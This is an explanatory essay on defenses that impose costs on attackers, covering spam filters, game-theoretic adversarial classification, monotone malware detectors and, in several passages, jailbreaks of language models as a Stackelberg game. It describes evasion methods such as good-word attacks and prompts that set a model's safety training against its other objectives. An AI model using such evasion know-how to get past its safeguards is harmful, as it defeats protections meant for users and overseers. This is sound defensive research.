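# Designing defenses that impose tradeoffs on attackers

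## Making an attack costly instead of impossible

An attacker can get past a tradeoff-imposing defense only by giving up something else they want. The attack may still go through, but it does less, costs more, reaches fewer targets or makes the attacker easier to trace. These defenses are used in spam filtering, malware detection and, more recently, the safeguards around large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

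Spam is a clear example. If a filter blocks a sales pitch because of the words it contains, the spammer can keep disguising the words until the message gets through. But the disguise also makes the message harder to read. Some recipients cannot tell what is being sold, others delete it because it looks so odd, and sales fall. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this attacker the "shifty spammer" and suggest that the lost sales may set a practical limit on how much disguise is worth using.

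Their spammer is hypothetical, and existing measurements are mixed. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, replaced letters in common English words with look-alike characters and asked paid annotators which versions they could read. About a third of the altered words in the resulting classification data were illegible. That rate can't be applied to real spam, because the words were shown outside sentences and the researchers deliberately generated many near the edge of legibility. In *VertAttack* (2024), a different disguise only slightly reduced readers' accuracy. Crowdworkers judged whether 100 disguised film reviews were favorable and got 77% right, against 81% for the same reviews in plain text, while automated classifiers got between 7% and 26%. Judging whether a review is favorable is easier than deciding whether to trust a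 strange-looking offer, so a disguise might hurt a spammer more than the four-point drop suggests. Still, a disguise that fools a classifier won't necessarily stop people from reading the text.

### Blocking, secrecy and tradeoffs

A defender who aims to impose a tradeoff considers both how many attacks get through and how much those attacks are worth to the attacker. In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams per 1,000 in his own mail and flagged no legitimate messages. He also put much of his hope in filtering's effect on the spam that still got through. A spam bland enough to look like ordinary mail would have little room for a sales pitch, and he expected it to sell badly.

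The argument depends on lurid pitches drawing more replies than bland ones, which is inferred from the fact that spammers bother to write them. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002), Graham admitted that how far replies would drop was "the big question" and that he had no figures for it. By the following summer, he reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003), bland messages made up most of the 0.3% of spam his filter was missing. He took this as good news, because the pitch had moved to a website one click away and each extra step loses customers.

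Obscurity differs from a real tradeoff because it protects only while the attacker does not know how the defense works. The two can look the same from the outside, since attackers fail or produce poor work in both cases, but the difference appears when they learn the design. Filters that followed fixed, published rules had this problem, and Graham noted that sophisticated spammers tested their mail on the popular ones before sending it. His test for any filter was how well spammers could do "if the spammers knew exactly what you were doing", which is close to a rule that cryptographers trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in the nineteenth century.

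### Scores, thresholds and the attacker who adapts

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, in this case harmful and harmless. Many classifiers compute a score for how suspicious an input looks and label the input harmful if its score is above a threshold.

Graham's filter shows the whole procedure in a few lines of arithmetic. It starts with a pile of spam and a pile of legitimate mail and gives each word a probability: the word's frequency in spam, divided by the sum of its frequencies in the two piles. In Graham's example, "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and in 3 of 500 legitimate messages, so its probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971. When a new message comes in, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

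score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₅)]

Graham set the threshold for spam at 0.9. Innocent words lower a message's score as strongly as suspicious words raise it. If the only two words that affect the score are "cash" at 0.971 and a friend's name at 0.05, the score is about 0.64, so the message gets through.

A false positive is a legitimate input that the defense wrongly flags or refuses, and a false negative is a harmful input that passes. Lowering the threshold for flagging produces fewer false negatives and more false positives. Graham tried a crude rule that flagged every message containing the word "click", and it caught 79.7% of his spam along with 1.2% of his legitimate mail. Stricter rules gave him more false positives, and he wrote that for most people, losing a real email is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. In *Better Bayesian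 Filtering*, he wanted every filter to have a "knob" for trading one error against the other; his own filter reduced false positives by counting each word's appearances in legitimate mail twice. Brunton (2013), in *Spam*, a history of the subject, points out that spammers exploited this leniency by writing borderline messages, which a filter has to tolerate if it must hardly ever lose a real one.

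Some disguises backfire because they score higher than the words they hide. In Graham's mail, the plain name of a well-known drug scored 0.9848 and a disguised spelling scored 0.9998, because hardly anyone but a spammer used the disguised form. The gap was unusually wide for him because he corresponded about spam, so the plain name often came up. The filter learned the disguise after a few examples.

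Malware detectors do a similar job on programs. According to Barreno and colleagues, a virus detector either catches a virus before it reaches a machine or finds an existing infection so that someone can remove it. The virus's writer wants it to get past the detector and then take control of the machine.

The harm from a language model usually comes from its answers. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime or for personal data, and many add filters that check what users type and what the model writes back. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets the model to answer requests these safeguards should block.

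In all of these settings, the opponent reacts to the defense. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack against it. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often some or all of the training data. They admit that this may overestimate attackers, but they prefer that to underestimating them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also considers the attacker's knowledge, along with goals and capabilities, when it classifies attacks on machine learning. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the term slightly differently, calling an attack adaptive when the attacker chooses the next prompt based on the model's earlier replies, which doesn't require knowing how the safeguards work.

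### What an attacker can lose

In the opening example, the message still arrives but is less useful to its sender because it sells less. Similarly, a jailbroken model may answer a forbidden question but get the answer wrong, a loss of accuracy that researchers now call the jailbreak tax. Early jailbreak studies did not measure it. Wei and colleagues got GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of 2023, to respond to more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tried, but they counted any on-topic reply as a success without grading its quality. The replies often seemed informative and accurate to them. Such a success rate measures how well the safeguards block replies, but not how much the attacker gained from them.

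Money and time are the second kind of loss, and spam shows how thin an attacker's margin can be. Graham cites a spammer who charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses. At roughly 15 replies per million, the client got 3,750 replies for just under $6 each. If filters cut replies to a hundredth, each reply costs nearly $590, and hardly anything sold by spam earns enough to cover that. Filters can also add labor. Bulk-mailing software could automate misspellings for all its users, but Graham observed that each spammer would have to rewrite a pitch in neutral language by hand.

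An attacker may also have to accept a greater risk of being caught. Finding a message that gets past a filter usually takes many attempts, and Barreno and colleagues note that an attacker who sends many trial messages must take care not to stand out. Evading a filter could also expose bulk mailers who claimed that everyone on their lists had signed up. In Graham's view, they could not forge their sender details and keep up that story.

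Scale is the last of the four. The words that make an email look innocent differ from one recipient to the next. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost like a password for Graham's inbox but would have done nothing for most other people's. A patient attacker might learn one person's vocabulary, but a single message to millions cannot contain the names of everybody's friends. Filters trained on each user's mail therefore make mass attacks harder, though targeted ones remain possible. This matters because spam that gets 15 replies per million is profitable only when sent in bulk.

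An attacker can often make up for one of these losses elsewhere. According to Brunton's history, the petty salesmen left once filters had ruined the ordinary sales pitch. Those who stayed turned to identity theft, card fraud and infecting computers, where one success could bring in thousands of dollars instead of five or ten. They also found far cheaper ways of sending, including botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Graham had assumed that spammers were already sending as much as they could. The filters imposed a heavy cost and drove out many spammers, but the trade that survived was more criminal and sent more mail.

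### Work factor

The idea of judging a defense by what it costs to defeat is much older than spam filtering. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a tutorial on protecting information in computers. It described the work factor, a comparison of the cost of getting around a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. Smith (2012) recounts how some of the tutorial's design principles became staples of the field while others fell out of use.

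Whether a password is strong enough depends on who is attacking. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone who has to type each guess at a terminal will probably give up, so the password may be adequate against that person. A computer that makes a million guesses a second can try them all in under half a second.

Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed the principle from physical security and warned that it applied only imperfectly to computers. A defender can calculate an attacker's effort when the attacker has to try possibilities one after another. But attackers can defeat many mechanisms in other ways, such as waiting for a hardware fault or finding a mistake in the program, and nobody can say with much confidence how long that will take. Smith reports that most practitioners have since embraced the principle, and that it drives the demand for longer encryption keys and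 more complex passwords. But he finds that the effort of guessing a key still often can't be compared directly with the effort of scanning a network for a badly protected server.

The same tutorial discussed using the risk of discovery as a defense. If a flimsy filing cabinet has an excellent padlock, a thief can still get the papers, but only by wrecking the cabinet, which the owner will notice. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that this would carry over to computers, where a clever intruder can repair the damage and erase the record of it. Event logs have since become a standard part of secure systems.

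Work factor measures the effort of getting in for a fixed gain, so it covers only some of what a tradeoff-imposing defense can do. A guessed password gives the same access whether it was found on the first try or the last. The disguised spam is different because the disguise that gets it past the filter also damages the spammer's message.

### Whose objectives compete

The phrase "competing objectives" can cause confusion here, because Wei and colleagues, who study jailbreaks, use it for a weakness in the model under attack. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with what the rest of the training rewards, and sometimes the model does not refuse. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not fix this, because the conflict comes from what developers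 train the model to do. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the phrase in the same sense.

A defense that imposes a tradeoff makes the attacker's objectives compete. A spammer wants a message that both passes the filter and sells, and a jailbreak user wants an answer that both gets past the safeguards and is correct. The defender has good reason to remove the conflict that Wei and colleagues describe and to intensify the conflict between the attacker's objectives.

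Sharpening a conflict between an attacker's goals is worthwhile only if the conflict lasts. Graham had two reasons for thinking that spammers could not rewrite their way past his filter. The first was that they would have to do the rewriting by hand, because software could misspell a pitch but could not rephrase it. "It would take AI to do that," he wrote. Language models have since removed much of that labor. The survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes an experiment in which phishing emails written by a language model worked as well as those written by communications professionals, and the 1,000 AI-written emails in *SpearBot* (2024) often got past automated detectors while remaining easy for people to read. Graham's second reason was that a spammer still has to ask the reader for something, however well the message is written. Both constraints looked firm in 2003, which raises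 the question of how to tell a lasting conflict from one that holds only until someone examines it closely.

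## Modelling what the attacker will do next

Whether a conflict between the attacker's goals lasts depends on how the attacker responds to the defense. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers a way to predict that response. The defender lists the attacks open to the attacker, works out what each would bring in, and assumes that the attacker will pick the best one. In a simple version, one attempt at an attack brings

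payoff = V × u × p − c

V is the value to the attacker of a fully working attack that gets past the defense. The usefulness u, between 0 and 1, is the share of that value left after the attacker disguises the attack. The probability that the attempt gets past the defense is p, and its cost to the attacker is c, whether or not it succeeds. Doing nothing has a payoff of 0, so an attack with a negative payoff is not worth trying.

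Suppose that V is 10, c is 1, and the attacker can choose light, medium or heavy disguise.

| Disguise | Usefulness | Chance of passing | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Heavy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The attacker picks medium disguise. Game theorists call this the attacker's best response to the filter, meaning the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does.

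Now suppose the defender gets better at spotting medium disguise and cuts its chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.3. The payoff from medium disguise falls to 1.1, so the attacker switches to heavy disguise, which still has a payoff of 1.7. The average value of an attempt to the attacker, before costs, drops from 3.5 to 2.7, even though the success rate rises from 50% to 90%, because the attacks that get through are much less useful. Counting only successful attacks could therefore make the change look like a failure when it helped the defender. The attacker's payoff fell by only 0.8, compared with the 1.4 drop for medium disguise, because the attacker could switch to heavy disguise.

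The attacker's position can also improve while the filter stays the same. Suppose that better tools raise the usefulness of the three levels of disguise to 1, 0.95 and 0.9, while the chances of passing stay at their original values. Medium disguise now yields 3.75 and heavy disguise yields 7.1. Language models that can reword a sales pitch without spoiling it help the attacker in this way.

Raising c affects only whether attacking is worthwhile, not which level the attacker prefers, because c is the same for all three. The attacker gives up once an attempt costs more than 3.5 with the original filter and tools, or more than 8.1 with the better tools.

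*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) describes the same tradeoff between avoiding detection and making money in malware that sends spam from infected computers. A detector raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails. The malware's author can avoid the alarm by sending almost nothing, but then earns almost nothing. The defender can't set the limit very low either, because ordinary computers send email too. The two may reach an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing what it does.

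### A filter that expects the disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) introduced an early and influential model of this kind. Its spammer earns a fixed amount for each spam that passes the filter and pays for every change to a message. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that would bring the message under the filter's threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the message would earn. The model has no separate term for the message's usefulness to the spammer, so the cost of the changes has to include any damage to the sales pitch.

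Dalvi and colleagues then worked out the filter's best response. An ordinary filter estimates how often spammers write a message like the one that has just arrived. Theirs estimates how often spammers would end up sending it, after disguise:

P(x′ arrives, given spam) = sum of P(x, given spam) over every original x that the spammer would turn into x′

The sum includes x′ itself only if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. An innocent-looking message therefore becomes more suspicious if it looks the way a disguised spam would.

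The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam that passed and lost 1 for each added word, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. The ordinary filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence of separate words much as Graham's filter did. On unaltered mail, it missed 94 spams and flagged 2 legitimate messages. Once the spammer could add words, it missed all 481 spams. The filter designed to account for added words missed 93 and flagged no legitimate messages. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams, while the new one missed 164 and flagged 1 legitimate message.

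These runs penalized a false positive ten times as heavily as a missed spam, the ratio Graham had suggested. Raising the penalty to 1,000 made both filters more cautious. The adversary-aware filter then missed 164 spams with added words and still flagged no legitimate messages.

The tampering even helped the filter reduce false positives. A competent spammer would have disguised anything that looked like spam, so a message that still looked like spam probably came from a legitimate sender. But the same reasoning could let through spam from a careless spammer who doesn't disguise it.

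The spammer in the main experiment also planned against the old filter, unaware that a new one had replaced it. Dalvi and colleagues then let both sides keep adapting, and the contest never settled. Words that the spammer added to look innocent soon became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The words then began to look innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. The filter's average payoff swung between two values but stayed well above an ordinary filter's in every round.

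The assumed costs matter too. Nobody had measured what adding a word costs a spammer, and the researchers chose the 20-to-1 ratio themselves. They also assumed that each side knew the other's payoffs, which they admitted was unlikely in practice.

### Committing first

An email provider usually has to deploy a filter before spammers can react to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits first and the other observes that choice and responds. Brückner and Scheffer built spam filters on this model in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), with the provider as the leader.

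They rejected two other approaches. One is to prepare for the worst case, as if the spammer only wanted to harm the provider. But a fraudster wants to make money, which is not the exact opposite of what the provider wants, so a filter built for the worst case can be needlessly pessimistic. The other is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own, in a game where neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. A spammer who can test messages against the filter does see the provider's choice. The Nash approach also gives no guarantee if there are several equilibria or if the spammer doesn't play the expected strategy.

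In their model the provider chooses a set of weights, w, that determine how much each word adds to a message's spam score. The sender then alters the message to lower its score, but pays a price that grows with the square of the distance between the new version and the old. In the simplest variant, with every message counting equally, the sender's best response turns a message x into

x′ = x − w/ρ

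where ρ is the price of change. The provider trains the filter on these altered messages instead of the originals. If change is cheap, messages move a long way, and the filter needs a wider safety margin for spam. As ρ grows, the messages stay put and the method turns back into an ordinary filter.

Brückner and Scheffer also counted the changes made by the sender in a more elaborate variant. With the penalty on changes, ρ, set to 4, the sender added an average of 14.6 words to each spam and deleted 17.6. At 64 the figures were 7.1 and 8.7, and at 1,024 both were below 1. Legitimate messages hardly changed even at the lowest penalty, because their senders and recipients want the same thing. The sender was simulated, but its choices show why the penalty on evasion matters to defenders. In the model, a higher penalty keeps spam closer to the examples that the filter has learned.

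The main test used four collections of real email. Each filter was trained on 400 of the oldest messages and tested on later mail in order of arrival, which in some collections spanned several years. The best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than a standard support vector machine, a common type of classifier, in 69 of 80 comparisons and worse in 6. It did about as well as a filter based on the Nash equilibrium, winning 16 comparisons and losing 14. On a collection that covered only a few months, the game-based filters had almost no advantage, probably because the spam had not had time to change. They also took much longer to train, and their advantage shrank as the amount of training mail grew.

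The spammers who wrote those emails were not responding to these filters. The results show that a filter designed for change stays accurate longer, but they don't test a forecast of how spammers would respond to it.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues reverse the order of play, so the attacker moves first and the defender then retunes the classifier. The defender still chooses which features of the data to monitor before the attacker moves. They use the predicted equilibrium to choose these features, because one that works well at first may be worthless once attackers have adjusted to it. The model can also help a defender decide where to add a cost for attackers. In online lending, for example, some applicants falsely claim to own a home. Before paying for a verification process, a lender can rerun the model with a higher cost for that lie to see what would happen if applicants had to prove ownership.

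### Why the defender may need to randomize

In the filters described so far, the defender chooses one rule at a time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) shows why a single fixed rule can fail when both sides can keep adjusting.

Their attacker decides how aggressive to be, for instance how many times to access a valuable server. More accesses bring a larger reward r, but getting caught costs d:

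payoff = r − d × (chance of detection)

In this model, the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. That assumption fits a fake-news site that has already collected its advertising money, or a malicious app that has already copied people's data. The researchers point out that it does not fit spam, because a blocked message earns nothing. In the formula V × u × p − c, by contrast, detection removes all of the attack's value.

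Suppose the defender flags everyone who accesses the server 50 times or more. The attacker stops at 49 and runs no risk. If the defender lowers the limit to 49, the attacker stops at 48. The defender can't keep lowering the limit, because legitimate users also access the server and each false positive hurts the defender. But if the attacker always stopped at the same number, the defender would flag that number. In most cases, therefore, the only equilibrium is for both sides to randomize.

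There are a great many rules that the defender might randomize over. With n possible attacks, there are 2ⁿ ways of deciding which ones to flag. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only thresholds on the attacker's reward, of which there are at most n + 1. Except at the ends of the range in use, the defender should choose the threshold at reward level rᵢ with probability

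(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / d

The formula makes the attacker indifferent between levels of aggression. In one example, each extra access is worth 1 to the attacker and detection means a loss of 120, so each threshold in the middle of the range has a probability of 1/120. One more access gains the attacker 1 but raises the chance of detection by 1/120, for an average loss of 120 × 1/120 = 1. Every level in that range is therefore equally good for the attacker, and there is no safe level just under the limit.

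If attackers favored a level of activity that legitimate users rarely reach, the defender could flag that level and catch many attackers with few false positives. At equilibrium, attackers therefore spread themselves over the more rewarding levels in roughly the same proportions as legitimate users.

Randomizing in this way differs from obscurity because the attacker gains nothing from knowing the probability of each threshold, as long as the result of each draw stays hidden. The mixture also limits the defender's losses to an irrational attacker, if the model's payoffs are right.

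The deterrent effect depends on the size of d, the penalty for being detected, relative to the value of each access. When each access became more valuable and d stayed fixed, the attacker became more aggressive. With a large enough reward, the attacker's best choice was to attack at full strength and accept certain detection. The model also uses the same d for every attack, which fits a ban from an app store better than a fine for tax fraud, which usually grows with the amount hidden.

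They used the model to test how much a defender gains by monitoring a second feature, whether most of a user's attempts to connect to other computers fail. Frequent failures are a common sign that someone is scanning for weaknesses. The defender's payoff rose sharply while the attacker was unaware of the new feature. Once the attacker knew about it and both sides had adjusted, most of the gain disappeared, leaving only the part that did not depend on secrecy.

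### When the payoffs are guesses

These calculations need numbers that defenders rarely have. In the example with three levels of disguise, the forecast was that the spammer would choose medium disguise, which scored 2.5 against 1.7 for heavy disguise. If the usefulness of heavy disguise were 0.4 instead of 0.3, it would score 2.6 and the forecast would be wrong. A defender would have trouble estimating a spammer's losses that precisely.

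The main objection to the game-theoretic models is that real defenders are often unsure who is attacking them, what those people want and what they can do. The models above, by Dalvi and colleagues, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, and Dritsoula and colleagues, all assume that each side knows the other's payoffs. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a review of the wider field, found that models usually allow for only one set of attackers, one set of possible actions and one set of payoffs.

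Adversarial risk analysis responds to this objection. The defender still works through the attacker's decision, but puts a probability distribution on each uncertain quantity instead of a single number. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) describes the simplest case. If the defender knows the attacker's expected payoffs from acting and from holding back, the forecast is a yes or no. If the difference between them is uncertain, the forecast is the probability that acting has the higher expected payoff.

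The same method works for a choice between two disguises. Medium disguise beats heavy disguise by 0.8 in the original example. If the defender's estimate of that gap has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, there is about a 79% chance that medium disguise is better. The defender should then prepare mainly for medium disguise, but also somewhat for heavy disguise.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) turned this into a spam filter in *Adversarial classification*. Their program simulates 1,000 spammers and finds the best attack for each. The spammers differ in what they gain from an attack, what they lose by changing a message, how much risk they accept and how likely they think they are to be caught. If 300 of them would make a particular change to a message, the filter gives that change a 30% probability. It then adds up the possible originals of an incoming message,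 much as Dalvi and colleagues did, but weights each by its probability.

In a test on 4,601 emails, the spammer could add one word to each spam. The ordinary naive Bayes filter classified 76.1% of the messages correctly, and the new filter classified 91.9% correctly. In a further test with two added words, the ordinary filter missed every spam in two of three collections. The new filter missed about 6% of the spam in one of those two collections and 31% in the other.

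The first test favored the new filter because the spammer's real payoffs lay at the center of the distributions it used. Naveiro and colleagues therefore also tested spammers whose beliefs about getting caught differed from what the defender expected. When the difference was small, the new filter and a standard game-theoretic one did about equally well. When it was large, the new filter was more accurate, and its accuracy never fell below 87%. A defender who allowed for much more uncertainty than there was also got worse results. This comparison varied only the spammers' beliefs, so it doesn't show what happens when the defender misjudges their gains or costs.

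A deeper difficulty is that a spammer's beliefs about the filter depend partly on what the spammer thinks the defender expects, which depends on what the defender thinks the spammer believes, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using a deliberately vague distribution there. Computing time is also a problem because the number of possible disguises doubles with every word the filter considers. Checking a random half of the possible original messages lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%, but checking a tenth lowered it to 84.1%.

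Probabilities help when the defender has listed the right possibilities but is unsure about the numbers, and they help less when an attacker does something that is not on the list. A model of spammers as salesmen would not have predicted the move into identity theft that Brunton describes, however wide its error bars. For this reason, *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* recommends modelling several possible sets of attackers and actions and letting the defender learn from experience which set is right.

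### Jailbreaks as a game

A jailbreak can unfold over a whole conversation. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models that conversation as a Stackelberg game with many rounds. In each round the defender, as leader, commits to accepting, refusing or redirecting a request, and the attacker sees the reply before choosing the next prompt.

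The extra rounds matter because a reply can be harmless in itself and still help the attacker. If the model steers a suspicious request towards a safer topic, it avoids an immediate failure, but the conversation continues and the attacker may build on the reply. A defender who looks only at the current turn would miss this, so Han and Zhu's defense simulates how an attacker might continue. It stores the prompts that led to jailbreaks, whether simulated or real, and blocks new prompts with similar meanings.

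An automated attacker made 200 attempts against DeepSeek-V3, a language model. Averaged over five runs, the number of successful jailbreaks fell from 79.0 without the defense to 39.4 with it. In runs of 100 attempts, the benefit varied considerably between models. Successes fell from 46.4 to 17.7 on DeepSeek-V3, but only from 33.8 to 27.2 on Llama-3.1-70B. The defense's simulations use the same general search method as the attacker in these tests, so an attacker who searched differently might do better.

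The payoffs are modelled much more simply than the conversation. An attacker gets 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. In terms of V × u × p − c, this fixes V and u at 1 and c at 0, so only p, the chance of getting through, can vary. A jailbreak counts the same whether the answer is correct or useless, so the model cannot represent a jailbreak tax. Failed attempts carry no penalty, so an attacker who needs only one success has no reason to stop before getting it, and the 39 successes are more than enough.

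The defender's payoff is −1 for a jailbreak and 0 for either a safe answer or a refusal, so a defender who refused every request would get a perfect score. Han and Zhu argue that their defense is well targeted because its simulations led to only about ten blocked prompts per run. But those runs consisted of an attacker's searches, and the experiments did not measure how often the defense would refuse a legitimate request.

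Other researchers have begun to measure how many queries or how much money an attack requires. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a success rate that gives an attack less credit the more additional queries it needed. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker on a budget would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain. The estimate depends on the price of each query, how common working jailbreaks are, and how much those jailbreaks differ, since ten minor variations on one trick indicate a less exposed model than ten separate weaknesses.

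In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the attacker also decides how much effort to put into searching for weaknesses. The defender moves first, choosing how much to spend on finding weaknesses before attackers do and how much on repairing them quickly after a break-in. Majumdar and Chavan derive the cheapest combination that makes searching unprofitable for the attacker.

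The reason for aiming at deterrence comes from an earlier part of the same work. Suppose there are N possible attacks, each round of testing finds each unrepaired one with probability at least ε, and repairs always work and last. The chance that any attack remains open after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. With 1,000 attacks and an ε of 0.05, 231 rounds are enough to bring it below 1%. But the number of possible attacks on a language model grows as conversations get longer and models gain access to more tools. The defender may then eventually repair every attack and still always have another one open. A persistent attacker can keep looking for it, so the defender also has to make the search cost more than it is likely to earn. Faster repair can help even when it prevents no break-ins, because it leaves the attacker less time to profit from each one.

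## Choosing a constraint the attacker cannot drop: malware and spam filters

The models in the last section treat how much an attacker loses by evading a filter as given, but the defender can influence this by choosing what the filter detects. The filter should detect something the attack needs in order to work, so that the attacker has to damage the attack to get through. If it reacts to something incidental, such as a particular spelling, the attacker can change that and lose nothing.

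Many detectors break this rule because they lower the score for harmless content. Graham's spam filter did this, so a friend's name could offset the word "cash". An attacker can then leave the harmful part alone and add innocent material until the score drops below the threshold. This is called an additive attack, or a good-word attack when the target is a spam filter.

### Good words

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much innocent material a spammer would need to get past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled as spam or legitimate. Both filters score a message by adding up a positive or negative weight for each word. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which sets the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

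A spammer with no feedback from the filter had to guess which words would help. With the best guesses, adding 112 words got half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, and adding 149 got half past a maximum entropy filter. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them. Very common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them.

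Spammers who could send test messages through the filter needed only 29 words against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy. Finding those words took more than 60,000 test messages for each filter. A quicker search took about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages, but spammers then needed 59 and 20 words, respectively. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to get 10 million spams past a filter, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

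The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was easier to fool. It gave some innocent words very large negative weights, so adding any one of them could get a lot of spam past the filter. A defender who compared the two filters only on unaltered mail would have picked the one that was easier to fool.

Of the defenses that Lowd and Meek considered, only frequent retraining worked. Before retraining, the attacks that used test messages cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After training on examples of the disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. But Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters with the same word lists used in the training examples, so the results don't show how well the filters would block spam disguised with new words. They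 wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

Additive attacks also work outside email. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes how researchers got phishing pages past a classifier in Google's Chrome browser by inserting features of harmless pages. In another case, adding content to malicious PDF files cut a detector's scores for them from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

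Malware authors have even less to lose from padding than spammers do. A spammer's customers have to read the message, and 150 stray words might put some of them off, although Lowd and Meek did not measure this. Nobody reads a program's binary code before running it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) note in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that malware therefore loses little value however much an attacker changes it, as long as it still runs properly. In the payoff formula from the last section, padding raises p, the chance of getting past the defense, and leaves the usefulness u at 1.

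### A score that additions cannot lower

Suppose a malware detector adds 3 points for one malicious feature and 2 for another, subtracts 1 point for each harmless feature, and flags any program that scores 2 or more. A program with both malicious features and no harmless ones scores 5. If the attacker adds three harmless features, the score falls to 2 and the program is still flagged. A fourth lowers the score to 1, so the detector misses the program, which does the same damage as before.

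If no feature may subtract points, the score stays at 5 however much harmless material the attacker adds. The attacker can lower it only by removing malicious features. In this example the attacker has to remove both, since removing one leaves a score of 2 or 3. The program may not work without them.

A detector whose suspicion score never falls when someone adds something to the input is a monotone classifier. Let x = (x₁, …, x_d) be a program's list of features, where xᵢ is 1 if the program has feature i and 0 if it doesn't. Write x ≤ x′ if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every i, which means that x′ has all the features of x and possibly more. The score f is monotone if

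x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

For a weighted sum like the one in the example, this means that no weight is negative.

Additive attacks fail because adding features never lowers the detector's score f. If the detector flags x at a threshold τ, then f(x) ≥ τ. Any x′ that the attacker makes by adding features to x has f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ τ, so the detector flags it too. This holds for any number of additions, even if the attacker knows every detail of the detector.

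The monotone rules can cause false positives because harmless features can no longer clear a legitimate program. Suppose a backup tool has the 2-point feature because it rewrites many files. Under the original rules, a single harmless feature would lower its score to 1 and clear it. Under the monotone rules, its score stays at 2 and it is wrongly flagged. The defender can raise the threshold to 3, but then malware that has only the 2-point feature gets through, and an attacker whose malware has both malicious features only has to remove the 3-point one.

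### What malware cannot easily give up

A monotone detector achieves little if the attacker can delete a malicious feature as easily as add a harmless one. On paper, anyone can change a 1 to a 0 in a list of features. Making the same change in a working program is harder, and a 2020 paper by Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on attacks that alter real programs. Herzog and colleagues adopt them:

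- The attacker must have a way to make the change.
- The altered program must still do what the attacker wants.
- It must look plausible.
- The change must survive any processing of the file before the detector analyses it.

Only the second constraint can force a tradeoff. Android apps, for example, have to list the permissions they use. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, that removing a permission from the list causes an error when the app runs. They also conclude that an effective defense often requires knowing which changes the attacker can make.

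Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, examined how easily an attacker could change the features used by an existing Windows malware detector. They found that many features are easy to change in one direction and hard to change in the other. A monotone classifier can safely use these features, as well as those that are hard to change in either direction. They discarded features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, and kept all or part of 8 of the 13 original feature categories.

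| Feature | Can an attacker easily get rid of it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Library functions the program loads | No, the program usually needs them | Keep |
| Files it reads, writes or deletes | No, ransomware has to read and write files | Keep |
| Use of a packer, a tool that hides a program's contents | No, the malware would become easier to recognize | Keep |
| No signature from a trusted company | No, the company would have to sign the malware | Keep |
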